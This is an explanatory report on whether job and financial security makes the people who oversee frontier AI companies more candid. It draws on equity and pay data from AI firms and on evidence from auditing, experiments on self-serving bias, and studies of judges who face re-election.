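# Does candid oversight of AI require that the overseers' jobs and money be secure?

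## Who oversees AI companies and what each overseer can lose

A small number of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable artificial intelligence systems. In this report, *overseers* are the people who judge whether those systems are safe and whether the companies handle them responsibly. They include company safety staff and outside evaluators who test new models for dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or computer break-ins. They also include trustees, members of the board that can replace the chief executive, and government regulators who enforce the laws that apply to the company.

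An overseer is useful only if he or she is candid. *Candour* means reporting one's best judgment, and how uncertain it is, to people who can act on it, even when the judgment is unwelcome. A company can respond to candour by dismissing a safety researcher, refusing an evaluator access to its next model, or voting a director off the board. A *reprisal* (lawyers say retaliation) is a loss that someone imposes on an overseer because of what he or she reported. The question is whether overseers are more candid when they are protected from reprisals, and if so, which kinds of security make them more candid and what downsides those protections have.

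Hardly anyone has directly measured whether AI overseers are more candid when their jobs and money are secure. A researcher would have to compare what overseers believed with what they reported, and companies usually keep both confidential. The closest studies examine the conditions for independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) covered twelve African AI evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. It recorded who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computers, money and model access behind it. Evaluators who controlled the design but not these resources never reached more than partial independence. The study did not check whether anyone softened a conclusion. Much of the evidence on candour therefore comes from older professions, such as judging and financial auditing, where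 job security varies and researchers can count decisions.

### The four groups

Safety staff work for the company they judge, which hires, pays and promotes them and can dismiss them. They try to provoke a model into misbehaving, study why it does so, and write the risk assessments that executives read before a release. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for employees of AI companies, lists the duties under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. One duty is to keep risk management staff independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. A large holding of company shares may conflict with that duty, since a finding that stops a release may also lower the share price. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, forbids retaliation against risk staff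 who report certain dangers.

Outside evaluators work for nonprofits such as METR, companies such as Apollo Research, universities or government institutes. The AI company cannot dismiss them, but it usually controls the access they need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when developers share non-public information, they typically do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence the timing and scope of an assessment and what the evaluator publishes. An individual evaluator may feel this pressure indirectly, through an employer that wants access to the next model. The state pays the staff of government testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, but the companies largely decide what those bodies may test. A newer arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside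 the company with access like an employee's.

Outside evaluators get support from several sources, and the source affects how much control they have over it. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the length of the grant, but free computing credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships and call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

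At most companies, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. At Anthropic, however, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested", meaning that they have no stake in the company's profits. A separate entity that belongs to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

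Two founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, also sit on the board. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, put each founder's stake at between 231 million and 244 million shares. At the November 2026 IPO price of $83 a share, each stake was worth roughly $19 billion to $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but the pledges are not legally binding. The directors chosen by the trustees therefore serve alongside two people whose fortunes depend on the company.

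The state pays regulators' salaries. In California, companies must report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the elected attorney general can receive reports from company insiders. A large developer that breaks its own published safety framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, as Kodama and Chen explain. In the European Union, the main regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Officials are not paid in company shares, and US federal law generally bars them from deciding matters in which they have a financial interest. They can still lose their office, budget or political backing, as well as the goodwill of a future employer. The movement of staff between overseeing bodies and the organisations they oversee is called the *revolving door*.

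| | Safety staff | Outside evaluators | Directors and trustees | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints them** | The company | Their own organisation; the company grants access | Shareholders; at Anthropic, a trust elects most directors | Governments, civil-service recruiters or voters |
| **Who pays them** | The company | Donors, governments or the company under contract | Usually the company | The state |
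| **Who can end the role** | The company, in the US usually at will | Their employer; the company can end access | Whoever elects them | The appointing government, within civil-service law, or voters |
| **Equity in the company** | Usually, and often a large part of pay | Not part of the job, though private holdings are possible | Founders hold a great deal; Anthropic's trustees should hold none | Not part of pay; conflict rules restrict holdings |
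| **Common next jobs** | Another AI company, an evaluator, a nonprofit, government | An AI company, government, research | Many have another main career already | Another agency, a law firm, a research body, an AI company |

The next jobs listed in the table are based on known individual careers, not a count. Miles Brundage, for instance, worked on policy at OpenAI before he joined AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. Such moves are common enough that Brundage and colleagues recommend a compulsory wait, called a cooling-off period, for people who move from a job in the industry to a job auditing it, or the reverse.

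### The terms of employment

Most private employees in the United States work under *at-will employment*. Their employer may dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. The law forbids dismissal only for certain reasons, including discrimination and some kinds of reprisal. Other countries often protect employees more. In Britain, for example, an employee with enough service can challenge a dismissal as unfair. Two colleagues doing the same safety work for one company in San Francisco and London may therefore have quite different protection.

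*Equity* is employee pay in the form of shares, or of rights whose value depends on the value of shares. One common form is the stock option, a right to buy a share later at a price set when the company grants the option. If that price is $3 and the share is later worth $83, the holder gains $80 before tax. Another is the restricted stock unit, a promise to hand over a share once the employee has met certain conditions, usually working for the company for a set period.

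Promised equity becomes the employee's own only when it *vests*, normally in instalments. A *cliff* is the minimum time an employee must work before any of it vests. Suppose a researcher receives 4,800 stock units that vest monthly over four years, with a one-year cliff. If she leaves after eleven months, she gets nothing. At twelve months 1,200 units vest at once, and another 100 vest each month after that. If the company dismisses her after thirty months, she keeps 3,000 units and automatically loses the other 1,800, without anyone making a further decision.

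The same mechanism applies to senior people. Gerut describes Dario and Daniela Amodei's stock units as vesting quarterly over several years, as long as they remain at Anthropic. Lower in the hierarchy, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who criticised the pressure on AI companies to race, gave up his equity to leave Anthropic, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

Even vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash, because they have no public market and the company usually restricts sales. A *tender offer* is an organised sale in which holders may sell some of their shares, often to outside investors. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion in such sales by June 2026. Whoever sets the rules of a tender offer also decides who may take part, which gives a company some leverage over former staff.

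A *clawback* takes back equity or pay that a person has already earned, whereas the researcher in the example above forfeited only units that had not yet vested. Companies use clawbacks against executives after accounting fraud, for example, but a contract can allow them for other conduct too.

Two kinds of agreement restrict what an overseer may tell others. A *confidentiality agreement* bars an employee from revealing trade secrets, unreleased models or customers' data. Some duty of this kind is hard to avoid in safety work, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses can help an attacker. A *non-disparagement agreement* bars a person from criticising the company, even with facts already public. Under OpenAI's exit papers until 2024, departing staff who refused to sign one could lose their vested equity. A person bound by both agreements may be unable to reveal a test result or to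 call the company careless, even if the criticism relies only on the company's own press releases.

### How much of the pay is equity

AI companies do not publish separate pay figures for safety staff, so the best available numbers cover whole workforces. OpenAI's British subsidiary discloses its annual pay because UK companies must file accounts. It had 110 staff on average in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, a summary of reporting by The Guardian, lists £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares. Shares thus made up about two-thirds of pay, or some £1.5 million per person on top of £0.8 million in salary. An employee who lost every share would still have been very well paid, which matters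 in judging how much hardship the threat of losing them involves.

Anthropic's figures describe accumulated holdings, not a year's pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) draws on the final prospectus for the company's initial public offering. Options and restricted stock units covered about 2.8 billion shares. At $83 a share, they were worth $232.5 billion, or an average of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. Subtracting the $5.2 billion that option holders would have to pay for their shares lowers the average to about $42.9 million before tax.

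Few employees hold a stake close to the average. The prospectus doesn't show how stakes are distributed, but *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an outside model that put up to 2,800 employees above $10 million and 600 early employees above $100 million. That would leave close to half the staff below $10 million. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) gives a lower count of at least 400 for the group above $100 million. Two safety researchers doing the same work could have stakes that differ by a factor of ten or more if one joined in 2021 and the other in 2026.

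Unvested stock is the better measure of what an overseer could lose by speaking up. The EconoTimes calculation includes 1.03 billion restricted stock units, worth $85 billion at the offering price, or about $16 million per employee. None had met their service condition on 19 November 2026, the day trading began. Without a special agreement, an Anthropic employee who resigned or was dismissed that day stood to lose that $16 million on average.

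Employees with vested equity can also lose money when the share price falls, even if their employer takes no action against them. Cameron reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, $14.17 above the offering price. That rise added about $40 billion to the value of all staff awards, or some $7.5 million per employee. If an employee's safety finding lowered the price by the same amount, the employee's colleagues would lose as much as the employee did.

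Selling shares reduces this exposure, and staff could sell 10% of theirs on the first day (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*). An employee who has already sold a few million dollars of stock can live without the next paycheck, and in that respect is more secure than most judges or civil servants. But the same employee may still hold several times as much in shares whose value depends on the next release.

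## What candour is, and the argument that it depends on security

A report is candid when it matches the overseer's judgment, including any doubts. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If she writes only that her tests "produced no conclusive evidence of serious risk", the sentence may be true, but the report isn't candid. Writing that the model is certainly dangerous wouldn't be candid either.

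### Candour and similar qualities

*Accuracy* is how well a judgment matches the facts. *Severity* is how harsh the findings are. *Independence* concerns the conditions an overseer works under, such as who controls their pay and access. *Courage* is the willingness to speak despite the personal consequences. None of these is necessary or sufficient for candour.

An evaluator who exaggerates a danger to please a donor is severe but not candid. Severity is easy to mistake for candour because reprisals mostly suppress harsh findings, but a rise in the number of warnings doesn't prove that overseers have become more candid.

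Three invented cases test the definition. In the first, a government scientist with a permanent post examines a model, finds nothing dangerous, and reports that she is 95% sure it is safe. A month later, users discover that it can break into hospital networks. Her report was candid but wrong, and her job security did not improve her tests.

A safety researcher has mostly unvested equity and could lose his job tomorrow, but he tells the board that the next release should wait. He is both candid and courageous. Since some people speak up with no protection, security can't be strictly necessary for candour.

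Another researcher has sold $10 million of shares and never needs to work again. Her closest friends built the model she is assessing, and she leaves out a worrying result to avoid a quarrel with them. She is financially secure but not candid, because she is afraid of losing her friends and money doesn't protect her from that.

The claim that candour depends on security is therefore best understood to mean that overseers will, on average, withhold less when they have less to lose. Candour also does not guarantee that anyone will act on what overseers report. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) note in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had an internal group to hold its auditors to high standards. The firm's leaders overruled that group's recommendations on Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud later helped to destroy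 Andersen too.

### The argument in four premises

The case for protecting overseers rests on four premises:

1. Unwelcome findings cost the overseer something.
2. The cost changes what overseers report.
3. Security removes the cost.
4. Security does no greater harm of its own.

**Overseers can lose work by reporting unwelcome findings.** Moore and colleagues review research that found companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical audit report. AI companies can also replace an unwelcome evaluator. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that these companies control access and largely decide who tests their models and how the results are interpreted.

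The main objection is that staying silent can be riskier than speaking up. An auditor who approves false accounts may face lawsuits and lose the trust of other clients, and a safety team may be blamed for a disaster it failed to predict. Moore and colleagues reply that these penalties are distant and uncertain, but a client's anger is immediate. The accounting firm may also have a reputation to protect, while the individual partner's career depends on keeping one large client.

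The risk of reporting a finding also depends on who hears it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. It also warns that employees may censor themselves during such a review.

**Overseers report differently when candour puts their jobs or money at risk.** Many professionals deny this. In 2000, a representative of the main American accounting body told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator: "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." Such statements are weak evidence, since a biased auditor might sincerely say the same. Nelson, an accounting scholar, made a more careful objection, wanting to trust the profession and collect more data before reforming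 it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform.

Nelson was right that the data were thin. Moore and colleagues concede that only indirect evidence linked a client's power to hire and fire auditors with worse audits. Stronger tests come from settings where the pressure varies, such as courts whose judges face re-election, and from an experiment in Gujarat, India, that changed who chose and paid pollution auditors.

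The argument assumes that security removes the penalties for candour. A guaranteed salary protects an overseer from poverty, but not from losing friends, influence or the chance of a better job. And if overseers' interests affect how they read the evidence, they may never reach the unwelcome conclusion that security would free them to report. The experiments on unnoticed bias described below are the best evidence for this second objection.

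**Security does no greater harm of its own.** Security also protects overseers who are lazy or incompetent. Moore and colleagues propose that a company hire its audit firm for a fixed period, perhaps five years, during which it could not dismiss the firm. A company that chose badly would be stuck with a poor auditor for years. Unlike a lifetime appointment, the proposal limits this harm by requiring a different firm afterwards, but the new firm would have to learn the company's business from the beginning.

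### When an overseer speaks

A simple model connects the first three premises. An overseer reports an unwelcome finding when

*V* > *p* × *L*

*V* is the value, in money, the overseer places on reporting. It includes a clear conscience and any penalty the overseer avoids by speaking up. *p* is the chance of a reprisal, and *L* is the loss it would cause.

On the first day of share trading, the average Anthropic employee has about $16 million in unvested stock. If she thinks reporting a problem carries a 5% risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $800,000, not counting salary. She will report the problem if doing so is worth more than that to her. If half of her colleagues value reporting at less than that, those colleagues will stay silent when they find the same problem.

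Security can reduce the expected loss by lowering either the risk of dismissal or the amount at stake. A law that cut the risk to 1% would reduce the expected loss to $160,000. Faster vesting that left only $4 million at stake would reduce it to $200,000 at the original 5% risk. But overseers respond to the risk they perceive, so a legal protection that nobody trusts changes little. Security also doesn't raise *V*. An overseer who expects executives to ignore the finding may see little point in reporting it, even if reporting is safe.

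In the model, people weigh a likely small loss and an unlikely large one in the same way. But Moore and colleagues point to psychological research suggesting that people tend to gamble when they must choose between a certain loss now and a chance of a worse one later. An auditor who is sure to lose income by speaking may therefore stay silent, even if a later scandal would cost more on average.

The overseer in the model also has only two choices, to report a danger fully or not at all. In practice an overseer can play a danger down by mentioning it only on page 40, or by calling it "an area for further work". This carries little risk for the overseer and is hard for anyone else to detect.

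### How withheld warnings spoil a clean report

An invented example shows how much damage silence can do. Suppose one AI system in five is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous systems but also 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The test flags 180 of the dangerous systems and 80 of the safe ones. The remaining 740 pass, including 20 dangerous ones.

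If overseers pass on every alarm, the chance that a system with a clean report is dangerous is 20 in 740, or 2.7%. If they instead suppress half of the alarms at random and issue clean reports, another 90 dangerous and 40 safe systems get clean reports. The chance then rises to 110 in 870, or 12.6%.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All alarms passed on: alarm** | 180 | 80 | 69.2% |
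| **All alarms passed on: clean report** | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |
| **Half suppressed: alarm** | 90 | 40 | 69.2% |
| **Half suppressed: clean report** | 110 | 760 | 12.6% |

An alarm means the same in both cases, so a reader who checked only the published warnings would find nothing wrong. But someone who trusted the clean reports would underestimate the danger by a factor of almost five. Homewood and colleagues warn that inaccurate reviews can create this kind of "false sense of security".

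If overseers suppressed one alarm in ten, the chance of danger after a clean report would be 5%, nearly double what it would be if they reported every alarm. If they suppressed every alarm, the chance would be 20%, the same as with no test.

A regulator who suspected suppression could treat every system with a clean report as carrying a 12.6% risk. But that would penalise companies with safe systems, which would have no way to show that their evaluator had been candid. The result also depends on which warnings overseers withhold. Clean reports would lose less reliability if overseers mostly withheld doubtful warnings. But if they withheld the warnings that would most anger the company, those might be about the most important products.

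### Bias that the overseer does not notice

The same numbers would result if overseers never hid anything but sincerely dismissed half of their alarms as flukes. Each report would match its author's judgment and so meet the definition of candour, yet the clean reports would mislead readers just as badly. Protection from being fired helps overseers who know the bad news and are afraid to report it, but not those who have convinced themselves that there is none.

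*The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, a 1997 article by Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that unnoticed bias is more common among auditors than deliberate misreporting. It holds that most bias arises while auditors are forming their judgments, when threats and appeals to conscience have little effect. Regulators usually assume instead that auditors judge fairly and may then be tempted to misreport what they found.

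Moore and colleagues call the gradual version of this process *moral seduction*. In their illustration, an auditor accepts an accounting practice that only just complies with the rules. A year later the client goes slightly beyond them, and the auditor doesn't object, because doing so would cast doubt on his earlier decision. In the third year he approves a clear violation and hopes that the client will correct it. By the fourth, he and the client are working together to hide their past conduct. The auditor never faced a single, obvious choice between honesty and fraud. The paper presents a theory based on other people's research and includes no experiment that follows auditors through these steps.

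#### The motorcycle case

The best-known experiments on self-serving judgment use a lawsuit. In 1993 George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and two colleagues gave 160 students the file of a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one side. Both sides read the same documents, predicted what a judge would award and named a fair settlement. They then tried to negotiate a settlement, and legal fees rose the longer they took.

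In Stark and Milyavsky (2019), *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, students on the motorcyclist's side predicted an award $14,527 higher than students on the driver's side did. The settlement they considered fair was $17,709 higher. These gaps are large, since the "judge", an expert who had valued the case for the researchers, awarded only $30,560. The students had no reason to lie in their predictions, because the predictions stayed private and close ones earned a small bonus.

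A later version changed when students learned their role. Some knew their side before reading the file, and others learned it only after making their predictions (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). MIT Sloan Management Review reports that the bias shrank substantially when students read the file before learning their side, and that almost all of those pairs settled quickly. Hard bargaining alone shouldn't produce this difference. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of the evidence.

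The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the comparison in a computer laboratory. Again, students who knew their side before reading settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. One of their statistical analyses favoured the hypothesis of no effect, although they judged the replication successful overall.

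Warning people about the bias didn't help. In follow-up experiments, students who had learned about it expected their opponents to be biased but not themselves. Paying for accuracy had no measurable effect either. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked better. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had some of 98 business students do this before predicting the award. The gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 among these students and $21,783 among the rest. Of the pairs who listed weaknesses, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

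That result may overstate how well the technique works. Stark and Milyavsky quote the full instructions, which also told students that the two sides' answers typically differed by $20,000, and that hint alone could have changed some predictions. In their own study of 468 law students, they cut part of the wording as too suggestive. Listing weaknesses still reduced bias in predictions of the award, but not in views of what was fair. They also note that other researchers found no benefit when practising lawyers tried the technique on real cases.

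#### Auditors and paid advisers

Professional auditors are closer to AI overseers than students arguing over a traffic accident are. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, recruited 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each read five difficult cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company under examination had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

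An eight-point difference is modest, but the only cause was a line about an imaginary employer. The auditors also had good reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and had signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. But the experiment can't show whether they gave their honest opinion or the answer they thought the role required.

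A second experiment addressed that problem with 112 volunteers, half of whom acted as advisers to the buyer or the seller of a company. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value. They earned $3 extra if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Both groups knew their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. The sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimates by $0.89 million, and the buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million.

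The experiment also varied the advisers' pay. Some received a fixed $9, others earned more if their client got a better price, and a third group hoped for future business from the client. The pay scheme had no significant effect on the private estimates. Even advisers with a fixed fee favoured their client in private, though they gained nothing from doing so.

This is some evidence against the premise that security removes the penalty for candour, since a fixed fee is a simple form of financial security. But with 56 advisers spread over two sides and three pay schemes, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. The sums were also tiny compared with an AI researcher's equity. Because even the advisers with a fixed fee were working for one side, the finding suggests that a secure income won't make a partisan neutral, but the study didn't test whether income security helps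 an overseer who has no client to serve.

### Advisers who want approval or influence

Economists have found reasons why people might shade their advice even without a threat of dismissal or unnoticed bias. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) gives one. In its basic model, which Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains in plain terms, a boss needs to estimate an unknown quantity. An employee can get a better estimate by working hard, but the boss can't see how hard he works. If she will never learn the true value, she can judge his work only by comparing his estimate with her own rough guess. She rewards him for coming close to it, so he learns to report what he thinks she believes.

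An analyst might conclude that a model carries a 15% risk of serious misuse, but gather that her boss thinks the risk is about 5%. If her bonus depends on seeming competent to that boss, she may report 8%. Such shading is especially likely in safety work, because a company that cancels a risky release may never learn whether the risk was real.

Flat pay would remove the analyst's reason to agree with her boss, but also a reason to work hard. Prendergast shows that a firm may still do best to give up incentive pay for the sake of honesty. The model formalises the worry that security may reduce effort even as it makes an organisation more frank.

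Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) describes a different motive. The adviser in his model wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, and cares about her reputation only because she hopes to influence later decisions. But the decision-maker can't tell whether she is impartial. If biased advisers usually recommend one course of action, an impartial adviser who recommends it will look biased too. She may therefore advise against it even when it is the right choice, so that the decision-maker will listen to her later. If later decisions matter enough to her, her current advice conveys no information.

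Some invented numbers show how this could affect a safety adviser. Suppose a board believes that 30% of safety advisers are alarmists, who object to every release. The rest are honest and raise alarms about 26% of systems, as in the example above. When an adviser raises an alarm, the board should increase its estimate of the chance that she is an alarmist from 30% to 62%. If honest advisers react by suppressing half of their alarms, the figure rises to 77%, which makes it harder for other honest advisers to speak.

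A guaranteed job wouldn't solve this problem, because the adviser fears losing influence, not income. The same motive can also make an evaluator too harsh. If the public suspects that the evaluator favours the company it tests, it may exaggerate a minor risk to show that it doesn't, so that people will believe its warning about a major one.

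## Life tenure and re-election: the evidence from judges

American states differ widely in how easily a judge can lose office. Some judges have *tenure*, meaning they keep the post for life or until a set retirement age unless they commit serious misconduct. Others must win a new term from voters, a governor or a legislature every few years.

### The case for tenure

English monarchs could once dismiss judges at will. The Act of Settlement (1701) ended that power by providing that judges would serve "during good behaviour", although Parliament could still remove them. A judge no longer risked his post by ruling against the Crown.

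Alexander Hamilton used the same reasoning when he urged Americans to adopt their Constitution. In *Federalist No. 78* (1788), he argued that courts could restrain the legislature only if judges had permanent tenure, because nothing else would do as much for their "independent spirit". He added in *Federalist No. 79* that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". A legislature that couldn't dismiss a judge might still control him by cutting his pay. The Constitution therefore forbids Congress to cut a federal judge's pay while the judge is in office. Congress may raise it, since inflation would otherwise reduce the value of a fixed salary over a long career.

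The original thirteen states all appointed their judges, but by 1865 voters elected judges in 24 of the 34 states (Shepherd 2009, *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?*). The reformers who favored elections also wanted independent judges, but they worried more about influence from governors and legislators than from the public. David Davis, a delegate to Illinois's constitutional convention, would "rather see judges the weather-cocks of public sentiment" than have them take orders from politicians. About nine in ten state judges now face voters in some kind of election.

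### Sentences before an election

Pennsylvania's trial judges serve ten-year terms, after which voters decide whether to keep them, with no opponent on the ballot. In *Accountability and Coercion*, Huber and Gordon (2004) examined 22,095 sentences that these judges imposed for aggravated assault, robbery and rape in the 1990s. They compared sentences from early and late in a term, allowing for the crime, the defendant's record and the range that state guidelines recommended. In one version they compared each judge's sentences only with others by the same judge, so differences between harsh and lenient judges couldn't explain the result.

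Judges gave longer sentences as re-election approached. Over a full term, the increase was between 24% and 37% of the median sentence, which was about 12 months. The lowest estimate, about three months, came from comparing each judge's sentences at different points in the term. Across all the cases, Huber and Gordon attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of extra prison time to the elections.

Their explanation is that voters know little about judges and usually hear only about sentences that were too lenient. If a robber gets a short sentence and robs again, the newspapers may report it, but hardly anyone finds out if his sentence is a year too long. A judge who wants to stay in office is therefore safer being harsh.

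A small risk of losing office produced this effect. Shepherd cites a count covering ten states from 1964 to 1998, in which only 52 of 4,588 judges (1.1%) lost such a vote. In the model *V* > *p* × *L*, the chance of a reprisal (*p*) was tiny, but the judge stood to lose a career (*L*). The low rate may also understate the danger to a lenient judge because, as Huber and Gordon point out, judges could be winning so often because they already give voters what they want.

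Judges might also become harsher with experience. When Huber and Gordon allowed for years on the bench, the estimated rise shrank to between 1.5 and 2.4 months. Elected prosecutors are a less likely cause, because they serve four-year terms, while judges in the same district reach their elections in different years.

Researchers disagree about whether approaching elections make all judges harsher. Huber and Gordon estimated that even the harshest judges became harsher. Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, also used Pennsylvania data, but they argue that judges try to correct their reputations, so strict judges soften before an election and lenient judges toughen. On either account, a defendant's sentence depends partly on when the judge faces election.

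Washington State provides a cleaner test because some of its judges had no election left to win. The state elects its trial judges every four years, and opponents can enter the race until a deadline in late July. *Crime, punishment, and politics* (Berdejó and Yuchtman, 2013) found that sentences for serious crimes were about 10%, or 6.8 months, longer at the end of this cycle than at the beginning. Judges also sentenced above the guideline range about 50% more often. The main analysis covered 18,447 cases of assault, robbery, rape and murder.

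Berdejó and Yuchtman found that judges serving a last term before retirement did not become measurably harsher as the election approached. The same judges had done so in earlier terms, when they were still running, so they weren't simply less sensitive to elections than their colleagues. Among judges who drew no challenger, the extra severity ended at the July deadline, when the danger to their jobs passed, rather than in November, when the governor and attorney general faced voters. Sentences for less serious crimes showed no cycle, and neither did sentences in neighbouring Oregon, which elects its judges on a different schedule. These checks leave few good explanations for the extra severity other than the judges' wish to keep their jobs.

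Neither the Pennsylvania nor the Washington study shows which sentences were right. Judges may be too harsh before elections or too lenient after them. Suppose a judge would give the same robber 60 months in one year and 66 in another. She may be imposing a sentence she doesn't believe in, which would be a failure of candour. Or the approaching election may change what she believes, which would be an unnoticed bias like the one in the motorcycle experiments. Sentencing records can't distinguish the two. Whichever explanation is right, the pattern faded among Washington's retiring judges, who had no election to win. Security may therefore reduce even unnoticed bias, if the bias comes from the threat and not from loyalty to a client.

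A threat to someone's job can change their judgment, but it doesn't always do so. Dippel and Poyker, in *How Common Are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing*, compared several states and concluded that judges become harsher before elections mainly where those elections are competitive. They found this pattern in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina but not in seven other states, according to Free Beacon's *Elections Make Judges Less 'Tough-on-Crime' Than Previously Thought*. Competition doesn't easily explain the result in Pennsylvania, where sitting judges have no opponent. On higher courts, Harvey and Yntiso (2021), in *Racial Bias in Criminal Appeals*, found that an approaching re-election had no additional effect on judges' votes.

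### Judges who depend on politicians

Appointing judges doesn't make them secure if politicians must later reappoint them. Shepherd studied more than 28,000 state supreme court decisions from 1995 to 1998, concentrating on civil cases in which part of the state government was a party. Compared with judges who faced only a yes-or-no public vote, judges who needed the governor to reappoint them were 7 percentage points more likely to side with the executive branch, and judges who needed the legislature's approval were 9 points more likely to side with a government party of any kind.

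Shepherd acknowledges that governors in some states may have had better cases. But judges who depended on the governor also became more favourable to the government as reappointment approached, by about 1.6 points a year, which better cases wouldn't obviously explain.

Shepherd's evidence on retirement is weaker than the Washington evidence. Among judges in their last term before compulsory retirement, those who would otherwise have needed the governor's approval no longer differed significantly from the baseline. But their estimated tilt towards the executive branch fell only from 7 points to 5, and the sample was about a tenth of the size, so the effect may have persisted undetected. Judges from states where the legislature decides on reappointment still favoured the government by 11 points, which Shepherd suggests was due to political loyalty. If she is right, they were repaying an old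 favour, and removing the threat of dismissal would not have changed their votes.

In another article from the same year, *The Influence of Retention Politics on Judges' Voting*, Shepherd reports that judges' votes follow the politics of whoever decides whether they stay in office. Judges who depended on Republicans tended to vote for standard Republican policies, and judges who depended on Democrats voted more liberally. Judges with permanent tenure or in their last term did not respond to this pressure. A reform that only transfers the power to reappoint may therefore make judges lean towards whoever receives that power.

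### When accountability works better

Accountability also has benefits. The threat of losing office can restrain an official with bad aims, and an election can remove one. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) models when these benefits outweigh the harm.

An official makes two decisions. Each time, one of two options is better for the public, and the official knows which. The public doesn't know, but it has a favourite, which is the better option with probability *p*. With probability *π*, the official wants what is best for the public, and otherwise she wants the opposite. A tenured official makes both decisions as she pleases, while an accountable official must win re-election to make the second.

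In Maskin and Tirole's model, an official makes two decisions. A tenured official makes 2*π* good decisions on average, where *π* is the chance that she decides well when free to choose. An accountable official who cares most about her job chooses the popular option first, whatever she thinks of it, which Maskin and Tirole call *pandering*. Once re-elected, she does what she wants. She makes *p* + *π* good decisions on average, where *p* is the chance that the popular option is right, so she does worse than a tenured official whenever the public is less reliable than the official.

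If the official cares more about the decision than about her job, she follows her own judgment even when voters can remove her. Voters then re-elect her only if she chose the option they favoured. They will sometimes dismiss a good official who made an unpopular choice, but on average they improve the pool of officials.

But if voters are likely enough to learn before the election whether the first decision was good, an official who wants to keep her job will make the good choice, even if she privately prefers the bad one. The table uses invented values, *π* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.6, to compare the four cases. In the last row, the official values staying in office twice as much as getting her way, and voters have an 80% chance of learning the truth before the election.

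| Official | Average good decisions | With the invented values |
|---|---|---|
| **Tenured** | 2*π* | 1.60 out of 2 |
| **Accountable, values the job most; voters learn nothing** | *p* + *π* | 1.40 out of 2 |
| **Accountable, values the decision most; voters learn nothing** | *π*[1 + *π* + 2*p*(1 − *π*)] | 1.63 out of 2 |
| **Accountable, values the job most; voters probably learn the truth** | 1 + *π* | 1.80 out of 2 |

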